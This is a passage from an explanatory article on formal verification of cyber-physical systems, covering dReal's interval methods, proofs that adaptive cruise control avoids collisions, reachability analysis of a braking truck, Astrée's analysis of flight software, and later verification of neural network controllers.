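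The proof that this problem is decidable uses the fact that the functions are continuous and cannot change much over a short distance. The algorithm lays a grid over the allowed values, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point. It then computes f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If a computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true value is below 5δ/8 in absolute value, so the weakened equation has a solution. Otherwise, the absolute value of f is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore more than δ/8 everywhere, so f is never zero.

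About 16,000 grid points are enough for the example. At x = 0 the true value is 0.0005, which is exactly δ/2, so the answer depends on which way the computer rounds, but both answers are correct.

A grid like this is useless in practice for larger problems, because four variables would already need more than 10¹⁶ points, but it helps establish how hard the problem is in theory. The problem is NP-complete with exponentials and trigonometric functions, provided that the ranges are bounded and the functions are not nested without limit. Like yes-or-no logic puzzles, it then belongs to a class where checking a proposed solution is quick but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time. The differential equations must be Lipschitz-continuous,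 which limits how sharply the rate of change can respond to a change in the state. These problems are still hard, but they are no longer impossible to solve, and engineers already use solvers for NP-complete problems every day.

### Searching with intervals

The practical algorithm is interval constraint propagation, which works with boxes of values instead of single points. It computes the range of each function over a box and discards any part of the box where the equations cannot hold. When it can't discard any more, it splits the box and continues with the pieces. For the example above, the first step is enough. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x² lies in [0, 1] and x² + 0.0005 lies in [0.0005, 1.0005]. That range excludes zero, so the algorithm returns "unsat" without using a grid.

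Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, give an example with more steps. The equations are y = x and y = x², with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2]. The solver proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the range of x and tries [1.7, 2]. There x² is at least 2.89, but y is at most 2, so it rejects this part.
2. It goes back to the rest, [1.5, 1.7], and removes [1.6, 1.7], where x² is at least 2.56.
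3. It removes [1.5, 1.6], where x² is at least 2.25. Nothing is left, so the answer is "unsat".

A more efficient solver would have finished at once, because 1.5² is already more than 2. If the solver still hasn't ruled out a box when the box is so small that the functions vary by less than δ inside it, it stops and returns "δ-sat".

For differential equations, the solver computes boxes that enclose every path from a given set of starting points. An ordinary logic solver handles the "and" and "or" parts of a formula and chooses which equations must hold together. Gao and colleagues proved that the interval method gives correct answers if the discarding step never enlarges a box, never removes a true solution, and keeps a box only if the computed range of each function over it includes zero.

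### What the answers mean for safety

An "unsat" result proves that the system is safe up to the number of steps checked, as long as the model is right. A "δ-sat" result means that the system either has a real fault or is safe but could become unsafe if its equations changed by up to δ. Gao and colleagues argue that the second case also deserves attention, since a system that such a small change makes unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This is reasonable for a physical device, whose parts never match their specifications exactly.

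However, δ is a tolerance on the equations, so its physical meaning depends on how the user writes them. Multiplying the example by ten gives 10x² + 0.005 = 0, which has the same solutions. But the left side is never below 0.005, so with δ = 0.001 the weakened version has no solution and only "unsat" is correct. An engineer who wants "δ-sat" to indicate real fragility therefore has to choose the units and δ with care. A false alarm can also come from a change that could never happen in the actual device. The user can rerun the check with a smaller δ, but this usually takes more computation.

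Every variable needs a bounded range, which is rarely a problem for a machine. The limit on the number of steps is more serious, because a system that is safe for ten steps may fail on the eleventh. One way around this limit is to find a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves and that rules out the unsafe states. The solver can check a proposed property, and "unsat" then proves safety for any number of steps, but somebody has to find the property first.

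The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of variables. In the worst case, narrowing each of n variables to a hundredth of its range takes 100ⁿ boxes. That is 10⁸ boxes for the four variables of Fenton's minimal heart model and 10¹³⁴ for the 67 variables of the largest model in the simulations. Discarding boxes usually avoids much of this work, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The solver dReal

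Gao, Kong and Clarke built the method into a solver called dReal. While building it, they found that errors in other software could make the solver wrong even though the method had been proved correct. In one rounding mode, the standard mathematical library in a 2012 release of the Ubuntu operating system returned a value above 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592, which is actually about −0.65. An error like this can make a solver discard a true solution and declare a dangerous system safe.

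To fix this, the team had dReal record each step of an "unsat" answer as part of a logical proof, which a separate, simpler program then checked, so the answer no longer depended on the numerical code that produced it. They tried this on inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and proved many of them automatically. The checker could not confirm every "unsat" answer, because some basic facts about curved functions are easy to compute numerically but hard to prove step by step.

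dReal also brought the method back to the heart. In 2014, Bing Liu and other members of Clarke's group applied it to two hybrid models of the heart cell's action potential, to choose between the models and to find parameter ranges linked to heart disorders. Unlike the 2011 analysis, this did not require them to replace the curves with straight segments.

In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Gao used dReal to check controllers based on neural networks. They trained a network to steer a system towards a target, together with a second function that works like a measure of energy. If this "energy" falls along every path, the system must settle at the target. dReal searches for a state where the energy does not fall, and any state it finds is used in further training. If it finds none, it returns "unsat", which proves that the controller is stable within the region checked, apart from a small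 zone around the target.

Researchers still used dReal as a standard of comparison in 2025, but newer tools had become much faster. That year, Haoyu Li and colleagues reported that their extension of α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier, was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on controllers for continuous systems. The extension computes bounds layer by layer through the network, while dReal treats the network as a long formula. dReal has the advantage of accepting almost any mixture of logic and continuous functions.

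### From heart cells to medical devices

The heart work also led to a larger project on medical devices. In May 2015 the NSF announced CyberHeart, a plan to use virtual hearts to test devices such as implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2015) reported funding of $4.2 million over five years. Smolka led the project. The announcement, *The human body as a new frontier of cyber-physical systems* (Dubrow, 2015), also lists Clarke, Cleaveland, Fenton, Glimm and Grosu, all from CMACS. New members included Rahul Mangharam of the University of Pennsylvania and Richard Gray of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medical devices.

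The change of subject made verification more manageable in one respect, because only the heart half of the model was still a hypothesis. The team planned to connect a virtual device to a virtual heart and look for flaws before trials on animals or people. Doctors could also use a model of a patient's heart to choose the device's settings before implanting it. Experiments on animal hearts were to compare the virtual devices with real ones.

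According to Smolka's *Compositional, Approximate, and Quantitative Reasoning for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), the project later took the name CyberCardia, and its main grant ran until April 2020. A separate NSF grant to Smolka paid for work with FDA staff on applying model checking and reachability analysis to defibrillators. CPS-VO, an archive of research on cyber-physical systems, dates that grant from December 2014 to August 2019. According to the project's website, CyberCardia, the platform can test devices faster and far more cheaply than existing methods. But the 2015 announcement made the same claim in almost the same words before the work had begun, so the claim is better evidence of the project's ambition than of its results.

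## Verifying control software for cars and aircraft

Adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes a car automatically to keep a safe distance from the car in front. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) used a mathematical model to prove that cars under such control never collide, however many there are and however often they change lanes. Their proof covers every possible run of the model, whereas Zuliani's team had estimated how often a fuel controller would fail. The proof does not cover the software of any real car.

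### A safe distance between two cars

The model begins with a leader and a follower on a straight lane. Each car has a position x, velocity v and acceleration a, with x′ = v and v′ = a. No car can accelerate faster than A. Some cars have better brakes than others, but in an emergency every car can brake with at least force b, and none can brake with more than B. The follower's controller may take up to ε seconds to react.

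The leader may do anything within these limits. The follower may always brake with at least b, and if it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may choose any other acceleration only if

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

where f stands for the follower and l for the leader. The right-hand side is the point where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as possible. The left-hand side is the point where the follower would stop in the worst case, in which it accelerates at A for the whole reaction time and then brakes with only b.

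Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, and a reaction time of half a second. In that half second the follower covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/12, or about 80.1 metres, to stop, for a total of 95.3 metres. The leader needs 30²/16, or about 56.3 metres. The follower must therefore brake unless it is at least 39.1 metres behind.

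| Reaction time | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 22.8 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 39.1 metres |
| 1.5 seconds | 81.8 metres |

Faster reactions shorten the gaps a great deal, but 18.75 metres of each gap come from the difference in brakes and would remain even if the follower reacted instantly.

Comparing only the stopping points is enough to rule out a collision while both cars are moving. In such a collision, the follower would be going at least as fast as the leader and, in the worst case, braking less hard. Its stopping point would then be beyond the leader's, which would violate the condition.

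### Why the proof needed a theorem prover

Loos and colleagues proved by induction that if the stopping points start in the right order, they stay that way for any number of control decisions, because every cycle of decision and motion preserves the order. Checking states one by one could not prove this, because positions and speeds are real numbers, the journey has no time limit, and A, b, B and ε have no fixed values.

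The team used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems that Platzer and Jan-David Quesel had presented in 2008, before the award. A theorem prover applies logical rules to formulas, so it can leave A, b, B and ε as symbols and cover all their permitted values in one proof. KeYmaera splits the controller into its separate options and replaces the differential equations with their solution, x + vt + at²/2. This leaves polynomial inequalities, which algorithms can always decide, unlike the formulas with sines that led Clarke's group to dReal. These algorithms can be extremely slow, however, and a person usually has to guide the proof.

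### From two cars to a highway

In the model of a whole lane, each car has an index i, and all cars choose their accelerations at the same time. Each car follows the two-car rule and needs information only about the car directly ahead. A stationary car marks the end of the lane.

Safety between neighbours then extends to the whole line. If car 1 would stop short of car 2's stopping point even when car 2 brakes with B, and the same holds for car 2 behind car 3, then car 1 is also safely behind car 3. The proof therefore splits into two independent parts, the two-car result and an argument about the line that does not depend on how the controller works. A manufacturer with a different controller would only have to redo the two-car part.

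This structure also prevents small delays from building up. In a long, tightly packed line, each driver brakes slightly later than the one ahead, and in some models the delays add up to a crash. In this structure, every car already has enough room to stop, whatever the car ahead does within its physical limits.

Lane changes add another danger. Two cars may merge at the same time, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it. The third car could then receive conflicting requests to slow down and speed up. In the model, a car may enter a lane only if it is safely behind the car ahead and safely ahead of the car behind, so no other car has to make room. A car changing lanes counts as present in both lanes until it finishes. With these rules, the result covers any number of lanes.

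KeYmaera checked the two-car proof. The proofs for many cars use a more general logic. Loos and colleagues give them in the appendix of a technical report and say only that such reasoning "can be mechanized", so it would be an overstatement to call the entire highway result machine-checked.

### What the highway proof assumes

The proof assumes that every car receives accurate data within ε seconds, can identify the car directly ahead, and can change its acceleration instantly. It also assumes that lanes are straight and cars have no length, although length is easy to add. Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors, curved lanes and unsynchronised updates to future work.

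The braking limits matter just as much. If ice halves the follower's braking from 6 to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres to stop from 30 m/s instead of 75. A leader that hits a wall also breaks the assumptions, because it stops harder than any brake allows. Engineers could choose a very small b and a very large B to be safe, but the gaps would soon become too long for a busy road.

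The work went only as far as a model and an online simulation and was not applied to a car. Platzer's group says on its website, in Symbolaris' *Case Study*, that some press reports exaggerated the results. Only part of the credit belongs to CMACS, since the paper lists its award, 0926181, alongside several other grants. Loos's overview of the research, *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway*, appears under one of those other awards.

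### The cost of lost messages

Wireless communication cannot guarantee that a message ever arrives, so assuming an update every ε seconds was unrealistic. In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013) replaced that assumption with a timeout. If no update arrives within T seconds, the car hands control back to the driver. They acknowledge award 0926181 as an NSF Expedition, again along with other sponsors.

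A long timeout means fewer handovers, but the controller must allow for the leader braking throughout it. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres apart, and each can brake at up to 10 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The formula of Loos and colleagues lets the follower accelerate fully if the timeout is one second, but requires it to brake at about 4.5 m/s² if the timeout is 3.2 seconds. To hold its speed with the longer timeout, the follower would need a gap of 96 metres.

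Longer gaps in turn make messages less reliable. In the radio model the team used, a single message gets through about 96% of the time at 50 metres, 42% at 100 metres and 4% at 150 metres. Cars send ten messages a second, so a car that stays 150 metres behind has about a 30% chance of receiving at least one within a second and a 69% chance within 3.2 seconds.

To find the best compromise, the team calculated the fraction of the possible range of accelerations that was safely available, counting a failed connection as 0. They averaged this over speeds from 45 to 75 miles per hour and distances up to 200 metres. The average peaked at 0.709 with a timeout of 3.2 seconds. This measures the range of accelerations available to the controller, not the share of possible traffic that the road carries. The average also gives every combination of speed and distance equal weight, although they would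 not be equally common in real traffic.

The two-car safety proof took 334 manual steps in KeYmaera, although a laptop could run it in 24 seconds. It guarantees that the follower can still avoid a collision at the moment of handover, but the follower may have to brake immediately and as hard as possible. The theorem therefore does not rule out a crash if the driver needs another second to react. Unlike the earlier controller, this one does not allow for unequal brakes. Both controllers existed only as models.

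### Every path of a braking truck

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can enter from given starting states. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. Reachability analysis needs less human guidance than a theorem prover, but it usually requires specific numbers and a limited time span.

Althoff, Le Guernic and Krogh (2011), in *Reachable Set Computation for Uncertain Time-Varying Linear Systems*, applied it to a truck with a yaw controller, which steers the truck to control how fast it turns about its vertical axis. They wanted to know whether the truck could roll over while braking and swerving. The calculation moves forward in short time steps:

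1. Start with the set of possible states and compute where it ends up after one step.
2. Enclose the old and new sets in one convex shape, which has no dents or holes.
3. Enlarge that shape to cover curved paths and all permitted inputs.
4. Repeat from the new set.

The team represented the sets as zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments to a centre point. A computer can add two zonotopes by adding their centres and combining their lists of segments, so the method handles many variables. In one version, 100 steps took 0.10 seconds for random systems with 5 variables and 3.64 seconds for systems with 100 variables.

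The truck model has eight variables, including the speed and the roll angles of the body and axles. Its controller changes settings at 10, 20 and 30 m/s. In the test, the truck starts at about 33 m/s and brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity (0.7 g) until it reaches 10 m/s, which takes about three and a half seconds. While it brakes, the steering may produce any sideways acceleration up to 0.4 g in either direction.

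Changes in the settings cause the main difficulty. The standard method cuts the set wherever it crosses a switching speed and encloses the pieces in new shapes, which adds states the truck cannot reach. Althoff and colleagues instead treated the settings as uncertain during a switch, letting them take any value between the old and the new, so they did not need to cut the set. Their method took 38 seconds instead of 85 and produced a tighter set. They report that it proved the truck would not roll over, which the standard method could not do.

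The proof covers infinitely many steering patterns, which simulations cannot do. However, the model assumes that sideways tyre forces grow in proportion to the tyres' slip. This assumption is doubtful near the limit of a tyre's grip, and braking at 0.7 g while cornering at 0.4 g comes close to that limit, with a combined acceleration of about 0.8 g. The model's parameters came from an earlier study, and no real truck was used. CMACS award 0926181 and the US Air Force funded the work.

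Checking manoeuvres on board would require much faster computation. In their 2011 talk *Advances in Reachability Analysis with Applications to Safety Verification*, Althoff and colleagues described a simplified test in which a car avoids a wrong-way driver at constant speed, which took 0.39 seconds to check on a desktop computer. The applications they listed were work with Toyota on intersections and with Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute on autonomous cars.

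### Requirements that nobody wrote down

All these methods need a stated requirement, but companies do not always have a complete list. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013), a study with Toyota, describes industrial requirements as often imprecise or unknown. Cleaveland's group had already worked with researchers from Fraunhofer and Bosch to try to recover such requirements from test results. They applied their method to a production automotive controller and found two requirements missing from its specification (Ackermann, Cleaveland and colleagues, *Automatic Requirement Extraction from Test Cases*, 2010).

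*Model-Based Testing of Off-Nominal Behaviors* (Schulze, 2018) describes a later version of the method, which works in a cycle. A program generates test inputs that exercise as much of the controller as possible. A data-mining program then looks for rules that fit all the results, such as "if the speed is 25 miles per hour or less, cruise control is off". The tool adds each rule to the controller as a monitor, and the test generator searches for inputs that violate the rule. The cycle ends when the rules stay the same for several rounds, typically three. In the 2010 study, tests that fully covered the software's structure gave more complete rules than tests designed without looking inside the software.

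Mined rules still need checking, because failing to break a rule does not prove it. A rule may also be true but meaningless. Schulze gives the example of a small system in which an internal clock ensures that one output is zero after start-up. There, the data miner may link an output to an unrelated input just because their values occur together. Some experiments produced as many as 100 spurious rules for each real one. Schulze reduced their number by tracing which inputs can affect which outputs.

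The rules describe what the software does, so if the software contains a bug, the miner may report the buggy behavior as a requirement. Better statistics cannot solve this problem, so an engineer has to decide which rules the designers intended.

Unlike the cruise control and truck proofs, this study examined software made for production. It is unclear whether CMACS funded it. *Model-based Specification Reconstruction*, by Porter, Lindvall and colleagues, presents a later project that had a separate NSF award.

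### Flight software and its certification

For aircraft, the most mature technique was Cousot's abstract interpretation, and its best-known success came before CMACS. In 2001, Cousot's group in Paris began developing Astrée, an analyser that checks programs for run-time errors such as division by zero, numbers too large for the computer to store, and access to memory outside an array. In 2003, it showed that the Airbus A340's primary flight control program, with 132,000 lines of code, contained no such errors. Airbus was using it on the A380's software by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight and almost five years before the CMACS award. In slides from 2007, Cousot said that static analysis would become part of software production for the A350.

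Astrée succeeded because its authors designed approximations for the calculations that flight software actually performs. One example is a digital filter, which smooths a signal by combining the latest input with earlier outputs:

xₙ = 1.5xₙ₋₁ − 0.7xₙ₋₂ + input

If the filter starts at zero and the input stays between −1 and 1, the output stays between about −9.3 and 9.3. Interval analysis cannot find this limit. Its bounds are 1, 2.5, 5.45 and 10.9 after the first four steps, and they nearly double at each later step. The analysis therefore warns of an overflow that cannot happen. Astrée instead encloses each pair of successive outputs in an ellipse. A suitable ellipse contains all the pairs that can follow from those inside it, so the bound stays fixed.

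Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues (2010), in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, report on this work and on a later analysis of software that monitored the docking of Europe's *Jules Verne* cargo spacecraft. They were also extending the method to programs that run in parallel and to the machine code that the computer executes. The German company AbsInt now sells Astrée, but CMACS did not pay for its development or for the A380 analysis. The award more plausibly supported Cousot's theoretical papers of those years, such as a 2012 framework for proving that programs terminate. It also helped to publicise the method when CMACS members visited the avionics company Rockwell Collins in May 2010 and Cousot gave the talk *Embedded software verification by abstract interpretation* there.

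Certification rules were changing at the same time. The A380 was certified in 2006 under DO-178B, which treated formal methods as an alternative that the developer had to justify. Regulators in the United States and Europe now accept its successor, DO-178C, published in December 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how abstract interpretation, model checking and theorem proving can replace some reviews and tests.

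DO-333 requires such an analysis to be sound, and abstract interpretation is sound by design. The developer still has to show that the tool is reliable and that the compiled program behaves like the source code. Proving that no division by zero occurs does not show that the aircraft turns left when the pilot steers left, so tests of the intended functions are still necessary.

### What the Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed

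JPL had strong verification researchers when it joined CMACS in May 2011, but little of its published work clearly belongs to the project. *Swarm Verification*, a NASA-funded paper by Holzmann, Joshi and Groce, had shown in 2008 how to divide model checking among many processors. Each processor runs a small search in a different order, so together they reach more of a huge state space than one long search would in the same time.

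A better candidate is a September 2011 paper by Scott Stoller and others at Stony Brook with Klaus Havelund of JPL. Monitoring software while it runs can slow it down, so the team let the monitor skip some events. They used a statistical model of the software to estimate what had happened during the skipped events, and from that the probability that a required property held. They tested the method on mission software for a Mars rover, which makes it a prototype. However, much of the work probably predates JPL's share of the funding, because the paper appeared only four months after JPL joined and Havelund had already published with the Stony Brook group in 2010.

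### From cruise control to learned controllers

Platzer's group released KeYmaera X, a successor to KeYmaera, in 2015. It relies on a much smaller core program, so a mistake elsewhere in the tool cannot make a false proof pass. The group later verified obstacle avoidance for ground robots.

The most important aircraft study concerned ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to warn pilots of mid-air collisions. It selects advice such as "climb" or "descend" from a very large table computed in advance. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues, including engineers from Johns Hopkins University, used KeYmaera to prove the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe. They compared these conditions with the system's actual table and found cases where its advice conflicted with them. The study shows what the proof method could do, but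 it is not a CMACS result because the FAA sponsored it.

The cruise control proof also suggests a way to handle controllers that learn from data. It allows a range of accelerations, so any controller that stays within that range is safe, including a neural network. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and Platzer used this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A monitor derived from the proof blocks unsafe actions while the program learns.

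In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer went further by proving in advance that a network always stays within the permitted range. They tested this on neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For some scenarios they proved safety with no time limit, and for others they found situations where the networks gave unsafe advice. In 2025, Teuber, Debasmita Lohar and Bernhard Beckert extended the approach to account for sensing errors and rounding errors in computer arithmetic. These studies used benchmark models and came years after the CMACS grants had ended.

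Their guarantees apply when the network receives distances and speeds with errors no larger than a known limit. A network that works out distance from a camera image is harder to verify because nobody has a precise formula for which images show a car 40 metres ahead.
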